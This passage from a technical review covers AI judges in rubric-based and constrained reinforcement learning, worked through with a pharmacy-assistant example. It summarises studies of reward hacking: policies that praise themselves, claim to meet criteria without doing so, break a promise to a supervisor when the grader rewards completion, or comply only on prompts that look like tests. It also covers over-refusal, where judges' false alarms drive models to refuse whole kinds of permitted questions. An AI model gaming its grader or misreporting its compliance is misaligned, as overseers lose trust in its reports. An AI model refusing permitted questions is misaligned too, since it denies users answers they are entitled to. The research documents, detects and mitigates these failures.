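The strong judge's figures are harder to interpret. On about 3,200 expert-labeled medical verdicts, it scored 80.2 on a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally, and the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9. The panel was hardly better than the strong judge, so some of the 15% to 28% may be disagreement between equally accurate judges. The weak judge scored 76.3, about four points below the strong judge. That test used finished replies from other models, and the small gap was a poor guide to how differently the two judges would perform in training.

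HealthBench, a public test of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, served as an external check. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper reports a quarter). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450. Each setup had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

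A developer can adapt the same measure to a limit on rule violations by collecting the prompts where the judge flagged the policy's earlier reply but passed its new one, and having people label the new replies. If 14 of 40 still break the rule, 35% of the apparent improvement is false.

### Three ways the judges failed

The team collected 53,447 wrong credits and had a language model explain each one. The explanations fell into three groups of similar size. Suppose the pharmacy allows a reply to quote a dose only if the reply also gives the leaflet's warning and refers the customer to a pharmacist.

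- **Partly met requirements (36.0%).** The judge passes a reply that gives the warning but not the referral.
- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The reply mentions "the usual precautions", and the judge treats the warning as given.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts a general remark about kidney health in place of the leaflet's specific warning.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges, and those proportions barely changed during training. A developer can therefore write test replies for all three types before training starts. Exploitation in these runs mostly consisted of a growing number of familiar errors, which are easier to look for than new kinds.

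### A warning sign that needs no second judge

Panel verdicts are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a measure that uses only the policy. The *self-internalisation gap* compares how the policy writes with and without the rubric in front of it:

1. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's instructions and has it write ten replies to each test question.
2. The policy then calculates the average log-probability per token of those replies twice, once with the rubric in view and once without it.
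3. The gap Δ is the second average minus the first.

The gap, Δ, is normally negative. If the averages are −0.90 with the rubric and −1.20 without it, Δ is −0.30. If the average without the rubric later improves to −1.05, Δ rises to −0.15, which means the policy's ordinary behaviour has moved closer to what it does when it can see the rubric.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The weak judge's score peaked at or near the end of training, after the policy had started to get worse. Across the three model sizes, stopping at the weak judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81% of panel reward, while using the gap to choose the stopping point lost at most 0.13%.

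The pharmacy could put its principle in the policy's instructions in the same way, but nobody has tested the gap on a rare prohibition. Averaging over all questions would probably hide a change in the few about doses, so the developer should calculate the gap on those alone. The measure also fails if the policy misses the same violations as the judge, because a policy that still writes anecdotes with the rule in its instructions would show no gap.

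### When the rubric is the problem

A more accurate judge cannot fix an incomplete rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's reply on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. When the panel compared overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's reply on 78.4%.

After training, the policy's replies grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On a seven-point scale, their scores rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual accuracy, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including specified content, while less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is a likely cause of the changes, although the study did not test it by training on a corrected rubric. How much worse the replies became is also uncertain, because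 the panel was told to mark down padding in the comparison without rubrics, and the policy's HealthBench score rose.

The pharmacy faces the same problem if its written rule is too narrow. A reply could avoid naming a number of tablets but assure a customer with kidney disease that "most people have no trouble with the full dose". If the rule covers only instructions, a judge that applies it correctly will pass this reply, and reference labels based on the same wording will also mark it as compliant. To catch such cases, some reviewers should read replies without seeing the rule and report anything they would not want the pharmacy to send.

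### How soon exploitation begins

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long a policy takes to find a judge's bias. They trained Qwen3-4B, another small open model, with the reward

biased score = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 · b

where b is 1 if the reply shows a chosen trait and 0 otherwise. The traits were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed layout. The team tried each on an instruction-following dataset and on HealthBench, making eight runs.

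Training exploited the bias in six of them. The team dated the start of exploitation to the step where the biased score had clearly diverged from the ordinary one and the trait was clearly common in high-scoring replies.

| Trait | Instruction following | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessings | Not exploited | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |
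| Fixed layout | Step 301 | Not exploited |

Training took longer to exploit a trait if, early on, the trait was less common in replies that did the task well than in other replies. The ratio of the trait's odds in the good replies to its odds in the rest was 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise on the two datasets, and slightly above 1 for the traits exploited first. This matches the earlier finding about conditional advantage, although each dataset had only three exploited traits.

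In five of the six runs, the trait's frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the start of exploitation. The fixed layout spread more slowly, probably because the model had difficulty producing it even on request. A developer who labels replies every 200 steps could therefore miss the whole transition.

Chance also affects whether a run collapses. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which five of ten runs against the same yes/no judge collapsed, mostly into empty replies that the judge accepted. One clean pilot run is therefore weak evidence that the next will be clean.

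General benchmarks may not reveal the damage. The policy that learned self-praise on the instruction dataset fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on a strict test of following instructions, but its score on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares replies, went from 10.3 before training to 10.5 after.

Wang and colleagues then built an AI agent to search the training logs for the start of exploitation. It had access to the prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not to which part of a score came from the bias. The best version compared early replies with late ones. It dated the start of exploitation to within 16 steps in five of the six cases, and to within 82 steps in the sixth, the slow-spreading layout. Monitors that read each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison does not show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

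### Replies that claim to comply

Self-praise also appeared in a study without a planted bias. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways to prepare a model for training on science rubrics. In one, the model imitated complete answers by a larger model that could see the rubric. In the other, it wrote its own answers and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each next token. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

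After 600 steps, the version that had imitated complete answers scored 0.830, but many of its replies described an answer instead of giving one. When asked to derive a physics formula, it wrote that the derivation was present, each section had a clear label and the response met the criteria. The judge gave this reply full marks. The other version supplied actual formulas and scored 0.648 on the same question.

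A keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first version's replies for such claims. The experimenters had the same judge regrade the flagged replies with instructions not to give credit for claims alone, and the average score fell from 0.830 to 0.422. Removing credit where the judge could not quote real supporting text lowered it to 0.404. Most of the drop therefore came from a weakness that the judge could largely avoid once its instructions mentioned it.

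The second version's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search had flagged just 1.7% of its replies. Since only those could lose marks, this test could not have found other kinds of exploitation. (Rubric Dropout, which a later section covers, tries to prevent exploitation of rubrics during training.)

The pharmacy's equivalent would be a reply that opens with "This is general information, not medical advice" and then tells the customer to take two tablets. The developer can delete such disclaimers and run the judge again. The rest of the reply is unchanged, so if the verdict switches from pass to flag, the disclaimer caused the original pass.

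### Policies that learn what their grader rewards

A policy can learn a single trick, such as adding a disclaimer, without developing a broader tendency to please its judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this broader tendency in OpenAI's model o3. They used versions saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

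The team made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's reversed these preferences. The team kept these claims out of the prompt because a capable model might recognise that it was being tested. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish the task.

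| Saved version | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference in log-odds, the paper's usual measure, grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In separate coding tests, later versions moved further towards whatever programming style the documents attributed to the grader. The effect of preferences attributed to users, leadership or the law changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved, so later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents.

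Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in this measure could be a sign of exploitation during training. Some evidence for this comes from models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one programming task, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in another. But Højmark and colleagues have not tested the measure as an alarm during a run. Using it also requires training extra copies at each stage, and a result near zero may only mean that the documents had no effect. The evidence of a rise over ordinary training comes from a single run.

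Teaching the pharmacy's judge to flag anecdotes removes the problem if the policy has learned only to write anecdotes. A policy that has learned to produce whatever its judge accepts is more likely to switch to another kind of violation that the judge misses. Such a policy might also follow the rule only when a prompt looks like a test, so some of the labelled replies should answer questions like those customers ordinarily ask.

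### What carries over to a judged limit

In all the training runs in this section, the judge or checker supplied the reward. Constrained training with a fixed λ is the same kind of problem, because r − λc is a single reward. An output with a missed violation scores λ more than it should, so the results above should apply, with λ as the reward gained from an exploit.

Changes in λ during training could affect how exploitation develops, but experiments have rarely tested this. While λ is high, evading the judge avoids a large penalty, which probably makes exploitation start sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues found that exploitation started sooner when the bonus for the biased trait was larger. As evasion spreads, however, the judge flags fewer replies, λ falls, and further evasion brings less benefit. Exploitation might therefore level off once the judged violation rate meets the limit, whereas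 a judge that supplies the reward keeps rewarding it. λ did change during training in Han's experiments, but they tested distorted probabilities, not a blind spot that the policy could learn to use.

Neither the judged violation rate nor λ can serve as an alarm, because both fall whether the policy learns to comply or to evade.

### Signs to watch

Detecting a large change takes far fewer labels than measuring the miss rate precisely. In the previous section's example, training raised anecdotes from 1% to 7.3% of replies to a dose question. If people checked 300 randomly chosen replies that the judge had passed, they would find, on average, about 3 violations before training and 23 afterwards. An alarm set at 10 violations would go off in about 0.2% of checks when nothing had changed, and would miss this change in about 0.1%. The sampled replies should answer different questions about doses.

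Other signs need fewer labels or none, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| λ falls, but labelled violations do not | Too few labels | Label more passed replies |
| A second judge rejects a growing share of newly passed replies | The second judge misreads a new style | Have people label the disagreements |
| A phrase, format or story type spreads among passed replies | The style is useful to customers | Add it to known violations and run the judge again |
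| Replies vouch for their own compliance | The disclaimer is accurate | Delete the claim and run the judge again |
| The judge passes every reply to most dose questions | The policy complies | Label several complete groups of replies |
| The self-internalisation gap widens after narrowing | The policy now responds differently to the written rule | Compare labelled replies from both stages |

Growing reply length is a weaker sign of exploitation. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, replies became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge, but also 2.8 times as long under the strong one.

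People should supply at least some of the reference labels, because a policy that exploits the judge can also fool a stronger model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write replies that also fooled the model serving as the reference. They also cite a test, outside reinforcement learning, in which a judge without access to the correct answers rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. A panel that was accurate at the start of training may therefore need to be checked against people's labels again at the end.

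## Detecting false alarms that suppress permitted replies

When the judge wrongly flags a permitted reply, that reply loses as much reward as a real violation, so training makes such replies rarer. The policy can sometimes avoid the flag by rewording, as one model did by switching to Chinese when its checker rejected English. When rewording doesn't help, the policy can avoid the flag by refusing to answer, because a judge that looks for forbidden content seldom flags a plain refusal.

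### When refusing earns more than answering

Suppose a customer asks for the maximum daily dose on an ibuprofen leaflet. The permitted reply earns a reward of 1.5. A refusal earns 0.5, because the customer learns nothing from it. If the judge wrongly flags a share q of the permitted replies, they earn 1.5 − λq on average, and refusing earns more when

q > (1.5 − 0.5)/λ

At λ = 2, the policy stops answering a kind of question only if the judge flags more than half of the permitted replies to it. At λ = 5, more than a fifth is enough. As λ rises, the policy therefore stops answering one kind of question after another, starting with those where the false-alarm rate is highest. The KL penalty makes the change gradual.

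When false alarms alone exceed the limit, λ rises even if the policy never breaks the rule. Suppose 8% of the pharmacy's questions are about doses, and the judge flags three-quarters of the permitted replies to them and nothing else. The judged violation rate is then 6%. With a 2% limit and a step size of 10, λ grows by 0.4 per batch at first, and it keeps growing until the policy refuses two-thirds of the dose questions. The log then shows the limit as met, but the true violation rate was zero throughout, and training has only stopped most customers who ask about doses from getting an answer.

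If no policy can meet a limit, the multiplier has no finite solution, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) notes. A policy can usually meet the limit by refusing. But the judge that Lin and colleagues checked sometimes flagged refusals with a harmless explanation, so a policy trained against it might have to refuse without explaining why.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* caps the multiplier. If the cap were low enough, the pharmacy's λ would stop there while the judged rate stayed above 2%, so the developer could at least see the problem. A developer who sees λ climbing should have people read a sample of the flagged replies. If 45 of 50 are compliant, a higher λ will mostly remove permitted replies.

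### Over-refusal after safety training

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward that ignored usefulness. The model received a reward of 1 when a safety judge classified its output as safe and 0 otherwise, and all the training prompts were harmful. Its refusal rate on a test set rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of those refusals were appropriate, because the set had 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones. But even if the model refused every harmful prompt, a 96.6% refusal rate means it also refused about 135 of the harmless ones, or 64%.

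A second version of the reward included a usefulness score and penalised refusals, though less than unsafe replies. The refusal rate ended at 5.3%, and an outside judge rated 86.5% of the replies safe, compared with 99.7% for the first version and 47.5% before training. Constrained training also keeps usefulness in the objective, but a large enough λ outweighs it. Including harmless prompts in the training mix helps too. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, 2026) includes them to stop the policy collapsing into strict refusals.

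Training a model to refuse harmful requests on one subject can make it refuse harmless requests on others. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation by having it imitate refusals, without reinforcement learning. In the most extreme version, the refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% on harmful political prompts and from 2% to 74% on the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, few of which concern politics.

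Safety training does not always suppress permitted replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports how often the open model Apertus refused harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones. After multilingual safety training, the refusal rate fell from 10.7% to 0.6% in Albanian and from 7.5% to zero in Arabic.

None of these measurements isolates the judge's false alarms as the cause of the refusals. Isolating them requires an experiment that changes only the judge's verdicts.

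### Twelve answers about former states

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, ran such an experiment as part of a study of 814 training runs. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned a reward of 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if the judge rejected it, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. There was no separate cost or limit. Each run used 750 training questions and lasted 120 steps, with a KL penalty.

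Most of the judges were open models about the same size as the models being trained. They were given the question and the model's answer, but not the correct answer, and returned a probability that the model's answer was right. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the main judge, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, including many wrong ones, and the models learned to answer almost every question. Yue and Vance therefore raised the cut-offs. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained model's answers. At a more lenient setting, it accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key.

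At the strict setting, any judge will raise false alarms by rejecting some right answers, though which ones it rejects depends on the judge. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On one of the three question sets, 83% of Llama's answers were right and the Qwen judge accepted 37%, so even a judge that ranked the answers perfectly would have rejected more than half of the right ones at that acceptance rate.

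That choice disproportionately affected questions about former states. Of the 750 training questions in that set, 17 asked for the capital of a country that no longer exists. Llama answered 12 of them correctly, and the strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" for the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being right, below its cut-off of about 98%.

To measure the effect, Yue and Vance wrote a separate test that asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of the questions about former states and all 65 about present-day ones. After training with the strict judge, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those 187 questions and to 1% of the present-day ones.

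Llama could still answer most of the questions it had refused. When Yue and Vance blocked it from writing "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them. A test that forces the model to choose an answer would therefore miss these refusals.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Veto*, found similar signs in models that other developers had trained. They asked 26 models questions from opinion surveys in the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. For 19 of 23 safety-trained models, when the model refused a sensitive question, its underlying probabilities were closer to the survey results than the answers it gave freely. The study used only 29 sensitive questions and did not trace the refusals to a judge's errors.

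### Changing the verdicts by hand

The judge's rejections alone don't prove that it caused the refusals. Llama might have been less sure of former capitals, so any strict judge could have led it to drop them. To test this, Yue and Vance copied the Qwen judge's rejections at the lenient setting into a fixed list. They then trained Llama against two versions of the list, one changed to accept all twelve former-state answers and the other to reject them all, and kept everything else the same.

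Llama refused to name 5% of the former capitals it had known when the twelve were accepted, and 90% when they were rejected. Each figure is the average of three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% and from 79% to 100%, respectively. Because only the twelve verdicts differed, they must have caused the gap.

A second test copied another judge's rejections at the strict setting and varied how many of the twelve the copy rejected, with two runs for each number.

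| Former-state training answers rejected | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four false alarms among 750 questions were enough to make Llama refuse most questions in the category. The 31% in the first row is less certain because it comes from two runs that gave 9% and 54%.

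### Why the policy refuses more than the judge rejects

The trained models separated former from current capitals much more sharply than the judge did. One strict judge, OLMo, rejected 84% of Llama's answers that correctly named a former capital and 46% of those that correctly named a current one. The Llama models trained with OLMo refused to name 89% of former capitals and 5% of current ones. They even refused 62% of the former capitals that OLMo would have accepted.

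The reward may explain this. If the policy can distinguish kinds of question but can't predict which of its answers the judge will accept, it earns the most reward by treating all questions of the same kind alike. "I don't know" earns 0.5, so answering earns more on average only when the judge accepts more than half of the answers. This judge accepted 16% of the right answers about former states and 54% of those about present-day states.

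The same arithmetic may explain why four rejections did so much damage. Llama got 12 of the 17 former-state training questions right, so with four of those answers rejected, about eight of 17, or 47%, earned a reward. That is slightly less than "I don't know" would have earned. The calculation is rough because it ignores the KL penalty and the model's uncertainty. However, Qwen refused only 41% of the former capitals in the same test.

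In constrained training, the break-even point changes with the penalty weight λ. For the ibuprofen question, it is a false-alarm rate of 1/λ, so as λ grows during a run, the model can stop answering a kind of question it answered earlier.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* offers separate evidence that refusals spread to harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. This 2026 study removed the openly harmful words from harmful training prompts. In safety-trained models' internal representations, the harmless questions the models refused were closer to the remaining wording than the ones they answered were.

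### What overall scores and a jury of judges missed

Models trained with a strict judge did not refuse more questions they could answer than models trained with an equally strict grader that used no judge. Yue and Vance built that grader from the answer key plus random rejections, and chose runs that said "I don't know" as often overall as the judge-trained models. Per 100 new questions, the models trained without a judge refused 26.6 that they could answer, and those trained with strict judges refused 25.5. The judges mostly changed which questions the models refused.

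| Source of the reward | Former capitals refused by Llama | Former capitals refused by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 2% | 0% |
| Answer key plus random rejections | 50% | 19% |
| Strict Qwen judge | 98% | 82% |
| Strict majority of five judges | 95% | 85% |

The loss was also hard to see at the lenient setting. With the Qwen judge, Llama scored about as well on new questions as it did with the default cut-off and gave only a third as many wrong answers, so a developer would probably choose this setting. But Llama refused 42% of the questions about former capitals that it had known how to answer, compared with 5% under equally strict random rejection.

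The five-judge vote failed even though it was better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a right and a wrong answer from Llama, it ranked the right one higher 90% of the time, compared with 82% to 87% for single judges. But the judges tended to reject the same right answers. When one of four strict judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three did too 76% to 88% of the time, so the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. A looser vote would have rejected only two to four, but Yue and Vance did not train with it.

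The problem extended beyond the former-states category. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the untrained model had answered correctly and with high confidence. Models trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

False alarms can be even worse when they are spread over every kind of question. On one question set, the answer key itself rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because it listed too few accepted wordings. Four of the six Qwen models trained with this key said "I don't know" to every question. When forced to answer, they were right 4% of the time, down from 26% before training, so they had also lost knowledge.

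### Errors on single answers barely spread

The verdicts that affected answers to new questions concerned a recognisable kind of question. Errors about individual answers mostly affected only the question being judged. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was three points.

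Yue and Vance also built a grader whose errors had no pattern for a model to learn. It accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong answers. After the model was trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of its wrong answers to training questions, because the model had memorised which wrong answers were accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of the model's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

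Correct verdicts on single answers also had little effect on new questions. Models trained with the answer key, or with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model could by sampling 32 answers to each question and abstaining where the answers disagreed most. The grader's knowledge corrected about one more answer in a hundred. The form of an answer did carry over. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, the models gave long answers to new questions in all eight runs, much as disclaimers and self-praise spread in the experiments on exploitation.

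A false alarm on one oddly worded reply about cough syrup would probably do little harm to the pharmacy model's other replies. But if the judge usually flags permitted replies about pregnancy, the model could stop discussing pregnancy altogether, even if those replies are a tiny part of the training data.

### How far the findings apply to rule violations

Yue and Vance used small models, short factual questions and a fixed reward for abstaining. Each setting had only two to six runs, and the effect was weaker in three smaller models. In constrained training, λ stops rising once the judged rate meets the limit, so the policy might keep answering some kinds of question that it would stop answering under a fixed reward. No experiment has tested this.

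It is also uncertain whether safety judges concentrate their false alarms in the same way. Yue and Vance tried to extend the study to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories. The two judges they used rejected harmless answers at similar rates in every category, so they could not test the effect on this task and trained no models on it. But other safety judges do concentrate their errors. For example, the older cost model that Pandit and colleagues tested flagged nearly all replies to harmless prompts that contained alarming words.

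In safety work, a developer who worries about missed violations may set a similarly strict cut-off by lowering the score at which the judge flags a reply. The judge would then reject replies that it rates as probably fine, as the judges in the study did, and it could reject far more of them on some subjects than on others.

### Testing for lost kinds of question

The pharmacy can look for this damage before, during and after training.

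1. **Count false alarms by kind before training.** The starting model answers permitted questions, people confirm that the replies comply, and the judge scores them at the cut-off it will use in training. In Yue and Vance's study, judges that rejected at most two of the twelve former-state answers cost the models no more than 12% of the category. Those that rejected seven or more cost them 28% to 98%.

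2. **Write probe questions that training will not use.** Fifty for each kind, such as doses for children, use in pregnancy and mixing medicines, are enough to show a large loss. Each permitted question should have a forbidden partner on the same subject. López-Ávila and colleagues tested one model on 1,539 such pairs and found that it refused 92% of the harmful prompts but also 33% of their harmless partners. *PowerBench* (2026) likewise compares refusals across similar requests, because a model's overall refusal rate may only reflect how cautious it is in general.

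3. **Record what the starting model can answer.** After training, the pharmacy counts refusals only among permitted questions that the starting model answered acceptably. This separates answers that training suppressed from ones the model never had. Replies that only tell the customer to ask a pharmacist should count as refusals when the leaflet has the answer.

4. **Compare with random false alarms.** A small control run uses reference verdicts, perhaps from a stronger judge, and flags compliant replies at random as often as the real judge does. The developer then compares the two policies at the same overall refusal rate.

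Comparing the trained policy with the control helps the developer decide what to fix. Suppose the trained policy refuses 60% of permitted questions about pregnancy. If the control refuses 15%, most of the lost replies result from how the judge treats that subject, and the developer should correct those verdicts. If the control refuses 55%, the judge is too strict in general or the limit is too low, and correcting the verdicts on pregnancy would recover few replies.

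Broad categories can hide the loss of permitted replies on narrower subjects. Strict judges rejected only 18% of the correct answers that Llama was sure of on questions about capital cities. This was the lowest share for any kind of question Yue and Vance counted, because most of the capital questions were about familiar countries. The pharmacy should therefore split "medicines" into narrower subjects, and split those again where flagged replies cluster.

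Results also vary between runs. At the lenient setting, five Llama runs with the same judge refused between 10% and 68% of the former capitals. The developer should run the probes on every policy it might release, even if an earlier run with the same judge passed.

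## Reducing the errors that training can use

Once a developer knows which violations the judge misses and which permitted replies it flags, they can repair the process in several ways. Rewording the rule comes first because it needs no training run. Retraining the judge on freshly labelled replies costs the most.

### Clearer definitions

An unclear rule can cause both kinds of error. If the pharmacy's rule does not specify whether a story about another customer can count as advice, the judge has to guess. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) warns that a judge given vague principles fills the gaps with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy comes from the judge rather than the principles.

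Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, replaced one-paragraph definitions of harmful content with much longer ones. Their definition of harassment is more than 300 lines long and includes required elements, a decision procedure, rulings on borderline cases and worked examples. To find gaps, they had models from different companies apply the definition to the same conversations. An AI model traced each disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafted a change, which a person accepted, edited or rejected.

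The table gives the number of disagreements with Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 real conversations, on whether someone intended harassment.

| Model | Paragraph definition | Detailed definition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 |

The first row shows the largest improvement in the study, a 57-fold reduction. But judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. If 5 conversations in 1,000 contain harassment, two models that never flag anything agree on all 1,000 and miss all 5 cases. Revising the harassment definition also raised the F1 score for harassment from 0.47 to 0.65, which is the study's more direct evidence of accuracy. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations caught. If those two shares were equal, both would be 0.65, and the judge would still miss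 35% of violations.

Some judges also handle long definitions poorly. In 93% of the disagreements between Opus and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three models, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation. It reacted to harmful keywords and did not apply the exceptions that followed them. A pharmacy that gives a small judge a long list of exceptions might therefore get more false alarms than it expects.

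Adding detail cannot resolve some disagreements. Most of the disagreements that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand were ambiguous cases in which the models cited different but real provisions of the same document. The pharmacy would have to say which provision takes priority, then relabel any reference cases that the ruling changes.

### Attacking the rule before training does

Judges that share a blind spot will not disagree about it. A developer can look for such gaps by writing replies that are meant to slip through. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, automated this for rubrics that a language model writes for individual prompts. Their method, RubricArmor, works in rounds:

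1. An attacker model writes a reply that should satisfy every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. The grading model scores the reply. If it earns full marks, a quality judge that cannot see the rubric decides whether the defect is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The method keeps the revision if the flawed reply now loses marks and a reviewing model finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

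The process stops after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In the pharmacy example, the attacker might write that another customer with bad kidneys took two tablets and slept well. If the judge passed this, the repair could add that advice counts even when it is presented as someone else's experience.

The repaired rubrics identified the better of two replies 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. The team then trained three small models with rubrics from each method. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, though some margins were small, such as 78.7 against 78.0 on one benchmark. GPT-4.1 graded these results and GPT-4.1-mini had supplied the reward, so errors common to both models could have inflated the scores.

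Repairs can also create false alarms. In one variant, the attacker described possible defects without writing replies that contained them. Accuracy fell to 71.7% on average and to 69.1% on one test set, below the unrepaired rubrics' 74.7%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that repairs for unconfirmed defects penalise valid replies. Even the full method scores only the flawed reply before accepting a change, so a developer should also run a fixed set of permitted replies through the revised rule and reject the revision if the judge flags more of them.

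One model played the attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a defect that this model never recognises would probably remain after every round. Using a different model as the quality judge, or having a person check a sample of its decisions, would reduce that risk. The loop needs many model calls for each rubric, but the developer makes them only once, before training. The pharmacy has one rule for all its prompts, so the loop is much cheaper there.

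### A more accurate judge

Large differences in judges' accuracy matter. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Smaller differences are a poor guide to how well the trained model will perform. In another study in their survey, replacing a standard answer checker with a far more accurate one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

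In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly compared judges' accuracy with training results. They trained two small policies on medical and science rubrics with two judges, and varied how the judges gave their verdicts. In one comparison, the judge either answered true or false for each criterion or rated it from 0 to 10.

The ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons, although they were not consistently more accurate. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, despite being less accurate in all four settings where the team measured accuracy. This is probably because ratings produce fewer ties between replies to the same prompt, which gives GRPO more differences to learn from. The overall result is weak evidence, because a fair coin would land heads at least 10 times in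 16 about 23% of the time. The result with the stronger judge is harder to explain by chance.

The pharmacy could use ratings in the policy update and keep yes/no verdicts for adjusting λ, but the study did not include a separate limit.

The order of the judge's output affected both kinds of error. Training with judges that gave the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. These judges marked more criteria as met, both rightly and wrongly, than judges that explained first. For a prohibition, the effect depends on how the criterion is worded. More "met" verdicts mean more missed violations if the criterion is "the reply follows the rule", but more false alarms if it is "the reply gives individual medical advice".

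Checking all criteria in one call saves money, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early or in the middle of the list. Each prohibition should therefore be checked in its own call, even if the judge checks the usefulness criteria together.

When an AI judge scores violations of a limit, the best way to test a new judge is to run it on the old judge's labelled mistakes. A new judge that is two points more accurate overall but still passes every anecdote would not fix the pharmacy's main problem.

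### Several judges

Suppose three judges each miss 20% of violations and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority misses a violation when exactly two judges miss it or all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%

If all three make identical errors, the majority still misses 20%, and the developer pays three times as much for the same verdicts.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

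k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges. At this correlation, no number of judges could exceed about 2.6.

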